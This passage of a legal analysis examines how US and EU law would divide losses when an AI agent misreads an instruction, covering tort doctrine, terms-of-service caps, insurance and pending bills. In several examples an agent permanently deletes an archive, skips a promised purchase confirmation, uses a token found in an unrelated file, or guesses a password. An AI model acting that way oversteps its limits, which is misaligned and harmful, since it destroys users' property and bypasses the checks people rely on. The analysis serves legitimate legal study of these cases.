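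Suppose the owner is tired of approval prompts and turns them all off, and a week later the archive disappears. The owner has removed the safeguard that would have shown the 4,112 files. The developer may also have given a clear warning. In Claude Code, for example, the setting that turns off approvals has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it unsafe in most situations.

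But developers can foresee that users will turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. A developer whose agent asks many needless questions has helped cause users to stop reading the prompts and turn them off. A court should therefore reduce the owner's award, perhaps by a lot, but not refuse it. The reduction should be smaller if the developer could have kept an automated check or a holding folder active in the background. If the developer made running without prompts the default, the owner switched nothing off, and the court should not reduce the award on this ground.

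**Use against stated limits.** The developer tells customers not to let the agent delete files that have no backup, and blocks it from emptying shared folders. The owner gets around the block. Arnold & Porter expects AI companies to argue that bypassing a safeguard limits or bars liability. That argument is strong here because the owner knew about this exact danger and bypassed the safeguard against it, so the claim may well fail altogether.

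A limit should carry less weight if the developer knows that many customers ignore it. If half of them ignore the rule about backups, breaking it is foreseeable misuse and should only reduce the award. A limit should not count at all if it contradicts what the developer sells. For example, nearly every customer would break a rule against relying on the agent without checking each step.

The ranking depends on assumptions about what users ordinarily do, and developers hold the records that could test them. A random sample of real instructions would show how many are as vague as the owner's. If a third of deletion requests name no folder, the developer cannot call the practice abnormal. The logs would also show how many users turned approvals off and how many approval prompts they had seen by then. The developer's own advertising may be the best evidence of what it led people to expect. If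 the sample requests on its website look like "tidy up my files", it will have trouble persuading a jury that the owner should have known to be more specific.

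## Whether tort law covers the loss at all

The agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs cost him $31.43 but caused no injury or property damage. Many misreadings have similar results, such as an unwanted purchase, an unintended contract or a wasted day. Under the economic loss rule, American tort law often leaves a purely financial loss with whoever suffered it, so a user who proves that a safer design was available and that the warnings were inadequate may still recover nothing.

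The rule is notoriously untidy. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm, traces it in *The Economic Loss Rule* to several older doctrines that courts later merged under one name. Two of those doctrines matter most for misreadings. One covers a product that harms only itself, and the other covers a stranger who loses money because of damage to somebody else.

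### A product that harms only itself

In Farnsworth's example, people injured by an exploding toaster can sue in tort, but the buyer of a toaster that won't toast has to rely on contract law. The best-known decision on this distinction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Delaval had made the turbines for four oil tankers. Some parts wore away or were installed backwards, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. The turbines had damaged only themselves. Justice Blackmun held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort, under either negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself.

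His main reason was that the buyer and the maker can agree between themselves who bears the loss. A buyer who accepts a narrow warranty pays less for the product and can insure against a breakdown. He wrote that "contract law would drown in a sea of tort" if every disappointed buyer could sue in tort instead.

Some courts had disagreed because they saw no real difference between causing a financial loss and causing an injury, and thought manufacturers could predict and insure against both. Others allowed a tort claim when the product failed suddenly and dangerously. Blackmun rejected that compromise too, because even an abrupt failure deprives the buyer only of what the contract promised. An AI agent's user therefore gains little by showing that the agent failed suddenly.

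*East River* was a maritime case, so it does not bind state courts on ordinary claims, and it concerned two businesses. But Farnsworth reports that every state now accepts its basic principle for products that merely don't work as their buyers expected. An agent that wastes its user's afternoon by misreading a request is much like the toaster that won't toast.

### A stranger's loss of money

A truck driver carelessly destroys a bridge, and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers. The bridge's owner can sue the driver, but the restaurant generally cannot.

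Courts worry that such claims would never end. Blackmun reasoned that if the charterers in *East River* could recover their lost income, the companies that subchartered the ships might claim too, and so might the charterers' customers. Similarly, in the PocketOS deletion, the rental firms lost bookings, their customers may have missed appointments, and the people those customers were due to meet may have lost business.

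There are important exceptions. Clients can sue their lawyers and accountants in tort for purely financial losses. Someone who reasonably relies on information that the defendant supplied for that purpose can also sue, such as an investor who buys shares because of a careless audit. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada succeeded on a similar basis.

Users could try to extend the exception for professionals to an agent that does an accountant's work. This argument would be easier to make against a developer that escaped product liability by calling its agent a service, but it would still succeed only if the court treated software as a professional adviser.

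Farnsworth thinks a blanket rule against recovering financial losses goes too far, since losing one's savings can be worse than a minor injury. He would deny tort claims for careless performance of a contract. In other cases, he would ask whether the claimant could have relied on a contract and whether liability would have a sensible limit. This approach still gives little help to a user whose agent misreads an instruction, because the user nearly always has a contract with the agent's supplier.

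### Whether a deleted archive is property

The owner of the design firm has a better argument than Fowler, because the agent destroyed something. Tort law covers damage that a defective product does to property other than the product itself. In *Saratoga Fishing* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that equipment a ship's first user had added counted as other property when the ship's new owner sued. By analogy, projects the firm created itself are not part of the agent. A spreadsheet the agent had built the week before would be a harder case.

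The developer's stronger reply is that files are not property in the relevant sense, and American courts have gone both ways on this:

- In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company took back a computer system it had leased to one of its agents, who lost access to his records. New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion, the tort of wrongly taking control of someone's property, because electronic records deserved the same protection as paper ones.
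- In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut wiped the settings from a company's computers. A federal court in Arizona held that "physical damage" in an insurance policy included the loss of the computers' use and functions.
- In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), an operator's error during an update destroyed a company's database. A California appeals court held that this was not a "direct physical loss" under the company's insurance policy, because the lost information had no material existence.
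- In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), customers complained that AOL's software had damaged their data and programs. A federal appeals court held that these were not tangible property under AOL's liability policy.

None of these cases decides whether tort law covers the loss of the archive. *Thyroff* concerns conversion, which requires an intentional act, and the other three decisions interpret insurance policies. *Ward General* has the closest facts, and it favours the developer. *Thyroff* has the better reasoning for a tort claim, since losing ten years of drawings harms a firm just as much whether they were stored on a server or in a cabinet.

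A product liability claim also requires the owner to persuade the court to treat intangible software as a product and intangible files as property. A judge who doubts the first may well doubt the second.

If the files count as property, the owner can claim the cost of recreating them and probably also the income lost in the meantime, because financial loss that follows from damage to one's own property is not *pure* economic loss. The client's claim may depend on who owned the files. A client whose own drawings were in the archive has lost property, but one who was only waiting for the firm to deliver its work has suffered pure economic loss, like the restaurant beyond the bridge.

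### What the contracts provide

When tort law doesn't cover a loss, the contract, which the developer wrote, determines who pays. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, cover both individuals and businesses and make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf. Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. If a purchase goes wrong, they are to take it up with their bank or payment provider.

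Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make the user responsible for all "Actions", and the user acknowledges that these may not "operate as you intended", which describes a misread instruction almost exactly.

The companies also limit how much they will pay if they are liable. The limits for individuals are in the same Anthropic document and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The limits for businesses are in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

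| Contract | Most the company will pay | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data |
| Anthropic, individuals | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | All damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law allows |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
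| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data |

If the owner of the design firm pays $20 a month for an individual plan, OpenAI would owe at most $240 for the $40,000 archive, and Anthropic at most $120. A small firm might well be on such a plan, since Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on Free, Pro and Max subscriptions. A business plan at $150 a month would raise the limit to $1,800.

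Business customers get somewhat better terms, mostly because they pay more. In its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation, so a customer could claim for breach of contract if the documentation described a confirmation step and the agent skipped it. The agreement also lifts the liability cap if OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic's business terms expressly apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability, so a customer could not avoid it by suing in tort.

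The contracts can even shift the client's loss back to the owner. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of the service or its actions. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations, for claims by third parties. If the client won $20,000 from the developer, the developer could ask the design firm to repay it, and the cap would not protect the firm because it limits only what the developer owes. Anthropic's business terms are narrower, but they still require customers to cover third-party claims related to data they provided, which might include the client's files.

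### When a court would refuse to enforce them

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that contracts between AI vendors and the businesses that deploy their agents do not bind consumers. For the same reason, a liability cap the owner accepted does not limit what the client can claim from the developer. The firm also expects courts to look closely at disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

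The owner agreed to the terms and needs a legal reason to set them aside. OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's business terms both apply California law to American customers. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also bars caps on damages for wilful injury, even between businesses, but it left companies free to cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract. In 2007, the same court refused to enforce a release that covered gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from reasonable care.

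An ordinary misreading is neither wilful nor grossly negligent. A developer that knew its agent was erasing archives every week and changed nothing would be much more exposed to liability.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which in California requires both an unfair way of reaching the agreement and an unfairly harsh result. A consumer who clicked "accept" on terms nobody could negotiate has some evidence of the first. The second is harder to show, because a company that charges $20 a month has an obvious reason not to accept liability for a customer's lost archive. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods and which courts sometimes apply to software, presumes that a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but it makes no such presumption about commercial losses. *East River* relied partly on the roughly equal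 bargaining power of commercial parties, so its reasoning applies better to a shipping company than to a five-person design firm.

European consumers are in a stronger position. Anthropic's terms for them have a similar cap of six months' fees or €100, but expressly exclude from it any liability that the law does not allow the company to limit.

### What insurers will cover

The owner could insure the archive, as Blackmun expected buyers to do, but may not know whether an existing policy already covers it. Douglas uses "silent AI" to describe the risk in policies that neither include nor exclude losses from AI. He cites a report estimating that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

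Some insurers have begun to exclude these losses. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, told Douglas that she doubts exclusions will spread as they did with cyber risks, because businesses use AI for almost everything. She expects insurers to adapt their existing policies, probably after a large loss.

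Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started the same year to insure AI agents. But a policy that depends on a decline in performance may not help the design firm, because an agent can misread an instruction even if its overall performance hasn't declined.

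### The eggs, Davos and the archive

Fowler's loss is the simplest. It is purely financial and arose from a service he had signed up for, so he would have to rely on the contract. Under OpenAI's current terms, the liability cap would not stop him, since it is never below $100, but the clause that makes users responsible for purchases might. The terms let him sue in small claims court but not join a class action, the usual way to make such small claims worth a lawyer's time. He has a better chance of getting his money back through his card company.

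Sebastian Heyneman's loss of 4,000 euros is also purely financial, so a negligence claim against the developer, of the kind Yao considers, would first have to overcome the economic loss rule. The people in Davos who expected 24,000 francs had no contract with the developer. Under American law they would need the exception for reliance, but it is hard to argue that the developer built the agent to give them information, so their natural claim is against Heyneman.

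The archive is the only one of the three losses that tort law has a good chance of covering, and only if the court treats files as property. Even then, the owner's contract may reduce a $40,000 award to a few hundred dollars.

This weakens all the views that would make the developer pay. A missing preview may be a design defect, but that does not make a purely financial loss recoverable. If a jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, the user gets 60% of whatever tort law and the contract allow, which may be nothing. Strict liability has the same problem, because the employer rule and the Rhode Island bill both require conduct that would be a tort if a human had done it, and a human assistant who carelessly overspends may not have committed one.

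The user therefore often pays, as the instruction-giver view recommends, but for reasons unrelated to who could have been clearer. To change this result, a legislature would have to list financial loss or destroyed data among the harms a victim can recover for, a choice also faced in drafting the AI LEAD Act and the EU's rules. It would also have to stop developers from using their terms to cap the award or pass the client's claim back to the user.

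## How US law and pending bills would allocate the loss

State tort and contract law decides who pays when an AI agent misreads an instruction, because no federal statute does. The legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil claims against AI companies to rest on negligence. The claimant would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm, which gets easier as incidents accumulate. The design firm's client could sue the developer and the firm together. The developer and the firm could then sue each other, much as a shop that has compensated a customer for a faulty product seeks to recover the money from the manufacturer.

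### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI system itself was to blame. It covers companies and people who used the system as well as those who developed it, according to the website Humanoid Liability. If the client sued in California, neither the developer nor the owner of the design firm could defend themselves by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete the archive.

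The law removes one defense but does not create a new kind of claim. Defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that they did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant shares the blame. Most of those arguments would involve the words "old client files".

A good lawyer can probably recast the forbidden defence, that the agent chose its reading by itself, as a permitted argument that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that reading. The ban may not change much for misreadings, since courts had already shown little sympathy for the excuse. When Air Canada made a similar argument in British Columbia, the tribunal called it remarkable and rejected it. The law also does not extend tort liability to purely financial losses, such as the price of Geoffrey Fowler's eggs.

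### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability under existing law instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm or face unspecified consequences, according to Eastland.

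Taken literally, Bessent's remark would make the developer pay for the archive, but he was defending existing law, which also includes comparative fault, the economic loss rule and the developer's own terms. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled "whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct those models to do". Courts can settle that only if someone brings a suitable case, and an owner whose contract caps the claim at $240 has little reason to sue.

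Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, is more optimistic, arguing in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer protection and product liability law can already do much of what is needed. He may be right about the cases now in court. But the dozen suits against OpenAI that Axios counts concern deaths, mental distress and an alleged public nuisance, and they may do little to establish who pays when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

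### The AI LEAD Act

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would change who bears the loss. None has become law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The most useful one for a misreading is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as S. 2937 in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill treats AI systems as products, which would end the argument about whether an agent is a product or a service. It would let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds:

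| Ground | What the claimant must prove | How it might apply to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The agent had no preview and no holding folder |
| Careless warning | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk that was not obvious to ordinary users | Nobody told the owner that the agent could permanently delete shared files |
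| Broken promise | The product did not match a material statement that the developer made about it | This works only if the developer had promised that the agent would ask first |
| Dangerous defect | A defect made the product unreasonably dangerous when people "used or misused" it in a foreseeable way | The same safeguards were missing, but the developer's care is irrelevant |

Every ground for liability also requires the claimant to show that the developer's failure was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one closely enough connected to it to justify holding the developer liable.

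The bill's rules on design and warnings largely follow the Restatement. Under both, a claimant need not offer an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A design that lets an agent permanently erase a shared archive without any check might qualify.

The bill is less clear about whether a claimant who alleges a dangerous defect must offer an alternative design. It uses a cross-reference to apply that requirement to claims of careless design, and does not repeat it for dangerous defects. The owner's lawyer would argue that proving the defect is enough. The developer's lawyer would reply that the requirement covers "any liability action" over an unreasonably dangerous design. If the owner's lawyer is right, the bill would be much tougher on developers than the law in most states.

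The bill's definition of "design" also helps the owner. It includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could hardly argue that the fatal misreading fell outside the design because no engineer planned it. The owner would still have to prove that the design was careless or defective.

The same definition covers the choice of training data, which leaves little room for Herbosch's idea of treating bad data as a manufacturing defect. Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog critical of the bill, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the drafters worked partly from an American Legislative Exchange Council model law and replaced its references to manufacturing with references to development.

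### Financial losses and contract terms under the bill

The AI LEAD Act counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm. This would remove the largest obstacle for people like Fowler and Sebastian Heyneman, who lost only money. The design firm's owner would no longer need to persuade a judge that computer files are property.

Fowler's strongest claim would be that OpenAI broke a promise, because Operator skipped the confirmation that OpenAI had said it would ask for. He would not have to prove carelessness or describe a safer design. The court could also make OpenAI pay his legal costs, which matters because few people would sue over $31.43 at their own expense. The bill would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, and it gives claimants four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Fowler could therefore sue until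 early 2029.

The bill would make it hard for developers to avoid liability through their terms of service. It makes unenforceable any term that waives a claimant's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability". A ban on class actions would probably be unenforceable. A $240 cap on liability for a $40,000 loss also looks unreasonable, but a developer would argue that nobody can insure a customer's life's work for $20 a month, and the bill gives judges no test for what is unreasonable. Some current terms also make the customer repay the developer if a third party wins damages. The owner could argue that such a clause unreasonably limits liability because it shifts the full cost from the developer to the customer.

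A drafting problem could prevent the design firm from suing at all. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its list of who may sue contains only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Under a literal reading, the owner could sue as a sole trader but not through a company. A generous court might treat the omission as an oversight, and Congress could fix it by adding one word to the list.

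### When the user would be liable under the bill

The AI LEAD Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own personal or commercial purposes, or for use by others. This is much broader than the usual meaning and covers Fowler using AI at home as well as an airline with a chatbot.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use and that misuse causes the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose or function and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected. Using the product as its developer intended is neither substantial modification nor intentional misuse. If the developer has not stated an intended use, the court infers one from the developer's target market and how the developer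 distributed the product.

A vague instruction alone would therefore not make the user liable under the bill. Typing "clear out the old client files" does not modify the agent, and the owner was not deliberately misusing it. A developer might try to get around this by announcing that its agent is intended only for precise instructions, but it would still have to show that the owner had been vague on purpose.

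This is a sensible result for Fowler and probably for the owner, but it is too lenient on large deployers. Suppose a company connects an agent to its customer records and outgoing email, sees the agent send private information to the wrong people and leaves it running. If the developer intended the agent for that kind of work, the company has neither modified nor misused it in the bill's sense. The bill would therefore direct the claim to the developer, however careless the company was.

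The user's protection also has gaps. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may be liable to the same extent. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, describes the deployer as standing in for the developer. The senators may have had resellers of foreign software in mind, but their definition of a deployer also includes the user. If a bankrupt start-up had built the design firm's agent and the agent was defective, the client could claim the full $20,000 from the owner. The owner would have a right to recover the money from the start-up, but the start-up may be unable to pay.

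The owner could also be liable under state law. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections. The client could probably still sue the design firm for ordinary carelessness or breach of contract, and the wording of the instruction would be evidence.

It is unclear how much of their own $40,000 loss the owner could recover, because the bill has no rule for reducing an award when the claimant was partly to blame. Its reference to foreseeable misuse suggests that loose wording should not defeat the claim. A court could treat the lack of a rule as a reason to award the full amount, or it could apply ordinary comparative fault. Under comparative fault, a jury finding that the owner was 40% at fault would reduce the award by $16,000.

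### Trahan's CLAIM Act

A developer with a good agent could still win under the AI LEAD Act, because the claimant would have to prove a defect, a broken promise or a lack of care. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a bill that, according to Stanciuc, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Supporters of strict liability want this rule for losses that no worthwhile precaution would have prevented.

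Trahan published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress use discussion drafts to get comments before they introduce a bill.

Reports differ on whom the draft would protect. Wu says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, whereas Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* refers more broadly to people harmed by AI systems. The design firm's client fits both descriptions, but Fowler, Heyneman and the owner fit only the broader one because each of them gave the instruction. If the draft protects only third parties, it would cover the client's $20,000 and leave the owner's $40,000 to state law. That limit would be defensible, since the case for strict liability is strongest for third parties.

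How the draft treats misreadings would also depend on what counts as "misconduct". The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design makes the developer pay only when the agent's act would have been a tort if a human had done it. If Congress adopted that limit, the developer would owe nothing for a misreading that a careful human might have made.

### The bill on hacking by agents

Hawley has a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described it as a plan.

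The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law requires proof of intent, and no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without any human meaning it to. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an agent's operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

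Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) gives a different standard for developers, reporting that Hawley wanted to make them liable for "reckless" design. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards, so developers' liability depends heavily on which standard the final text uses.

Most misreadings don't involve hacking. The owner had opened the archive to the agent, and nobody broke into anything at Davos. But an agent could misread which methods an instruction allows and hack something as a result. Suppose a shop manager tells an agent to "get the supplier's latest prices", and it guesses the password to the supplier's private website. According to 葉, the manager would owe nothing unless they knew the agent was likely to do this, and the developer would pay if it had neglected reasonable safeguards. The bill would then allocate the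 loss quite clearly, but only for the unusual misreadings that lead to hacking.

PocketOS is a borderline case. The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, which looks like unauthorised access, but the account belonged to the company itself. Courts may also be reluctant to treat an agent as a hacker when it works for someone who has a right to use the account. According to Independent Tribune, a federal appeals court found in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered private customer accounts on behalf of their users.

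Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators at a hearing on 30 September that common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations. LaCasse reports that he also proposed two additions. The first would let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The second would make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injury or death connected with such an attack. Neither would help the owner of a deleted archive, because both apply only to cyberattacks.

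### Warner's duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to addressing misreadings directly. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would require large online platforms to give access to agents that act for their users, for instance by shopping or managing an account. In return, companies that provide those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and accept duties that customers could not waive.

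The *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the agent's main duty as loyalty to the user. Davis Wright Tremaine lists others, including avoiding foreseeable harm, keeping auditable records, and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The agent must also follow the user's instructions *and expectations*. This resembles the rule for human agents, who must interpret an order as a reasonable and loyal person would. An AI agent that chose a reading its user plainly would not want could breach the duty even if the instruction's wording allowed that reading.

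The bill does not turn that duty into a rule about who bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The firm finds nothing in the bill that allocates such a loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider. The bill also does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, the question Heyneman and the Davos organisers would have argued about.

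The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill and could seek penalties for each affected user or remove a provider from the register. A penalty would give the provider a reason to build a better agent, but would not itself reimburse a user for a hotel bill. A user who sued for negligence could cite a breach of the duty as evidence, and the records would help show what the agent had seen and done. The owner of the design firm would gain little, because the bill concerns agents on large online platforms and the archive was a work folder.

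### Blackburn's duty of care

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. The draft would place a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm sees this as a move towards product liability.

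Misreadings are foreseeable, so a developer that sold an agent with no check before permanent deletions could well be in breach of its duty. A duty on deployers would also cover the careless company that the AI LEAD Act would not hold liable. But ordinary negligence law already asks whether a defendant took reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so a duty in those terms would clarify who owes it but not do much to clarify how to divide a loss. A court would still have to decide how much blame to assign to the person who wrote "old client files".

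### Lummis's protection for developers

The RISE Act (S. 2081), proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would instead shift some losses from developers to professional users. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve clients. Lummis told NBC News in a statement that the final responsibility for professional advice would rest with the licensed person who gives it. The bill would require some transparency from developers in exchange, and would not protect those that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct.

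Suppose an accountant tells an agent to "finish the Harris return", meaning prepare a draft. The agent files the return with last year's figures, and the client has to pay a penalty. If the developer qualified for immunity under the bill, neither the client nor the accountant could recover from it under state tort law. The client would seek compensation from the accountant, who would have to bear the loss or rely on insurance. Because the bill protects developers from liability for errors, the developer would readily call the filing an error, though in most lawsuits it would argue that its agent had read the instruction reasonably.

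This rule makes some sense when a professional can check the work before it reaches a client. An accountant knows what a finished return should look like and carries insurance for mistakes. The rule is much harder to justify if the agent acts before anyone can check, because the accountant can't use that expertise to catch the mistake. It would also give developers less reason to add a confirmation step to the tools whose mistakes can do the most damage.

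The design firm's owner would probably be unaffected, because graphic designers don't usually need a licence. An architect with the same archive might be affected, depending largely on whether tidying up old drawings counts as providing a professional service.

### Whether state claims would survive

The owner and the client now depend on state law, so a federal law that preempted (overrode) it could matter more to them than any of these bills. On 4 June 2026, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Mollenkamp reports that the 269-page text would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years.

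In return, large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions civil penalties and injunctions for developers that don't comply. These measures may make AI safer, but they are not designed to compensate someone who has lost files.

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar bill that would override state AI laws and give developers a duty to guard against catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they had not published a text. Misreading an email about a late launch is not a catastrophe, so this duty would not replace a state claim either.

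Whether state tort claims survived would depend on how Congress worded the override. A ban on state laws about AI development would most naturally apply to statutes written for AI companies, such as rules on safety testing. The owner's negligence claim would have a good chance of surviving because it relies on general principles that judges developed long before computers.

A ban on states "regulating" AI could be far more damaging. A 2025 Senate Commerce Committee document attacking an earlier proposal of that kind argued that the Supreme Court treats common law and product liability claims as regulation. On that reading, the ban would have blocked even wrongful death suits. But the Court's decisions vary with the wording of each statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred injured patients' tort claims.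 In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a claim over a boat engine because a ban on state "laws or regulations" did not naturally include common law.

Congress can avoid the doubt with a savings clause, which lists the laws that preemption leaves in place. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in its summary of her draft that the Act would not preempt "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence". Ordinary negligence and product liability law fit that description. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the clause may leave so much room for state law that the draft would not create the single federal rulebook it promises. Leaving that room would help the owner and the client. The RISE Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, instead expressly preempts state claims over the errors it covers, except those for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside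 professional use.

California's AB 316 is more at risk than general negligence law because it was written specifically for AI. Its defenders could say that it governs what a defendant may argue in court, not how companies develop their systems. If that argument failed, developers in California could again try blaming the agent, although a judge applying ordinary negligence law might well reject that excuse even without a statute.

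## How EU law would allocate the loss, and how the two systems differ

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles two questions that still divide American courts. It treats an AI agent as a product and allows a victim to recover for deleted files. But only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for files that nobody uses for work. The design firm would therefore get nothing under it for the archive. A father whose agent erased the family photographs could get something without having to prove that anyone had been careless.

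### When and where the rules apply

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires the EU's member states to write certain rules into their own law, and it replaces a directive of 1985. It originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the start to "after 8 December".

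Agents already on sale stay under the old rules, at least until their developers substantially modify them. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification arrives in a software update. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, Article 4(18) counts a change as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. An update that let an email assistant delete shared folders might well qualify.

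By early December 2026, at least four of the 27 member states had passed the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October and that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. The Swedish law would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from Sweden's parliament, Sveriges riksdag. In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

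These delays could cost victims money. A person cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company, so in a country that is late in adopting the directive, the father would have to sue under the old national law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive, but only where the law's wording allows.

### Who would have to pay

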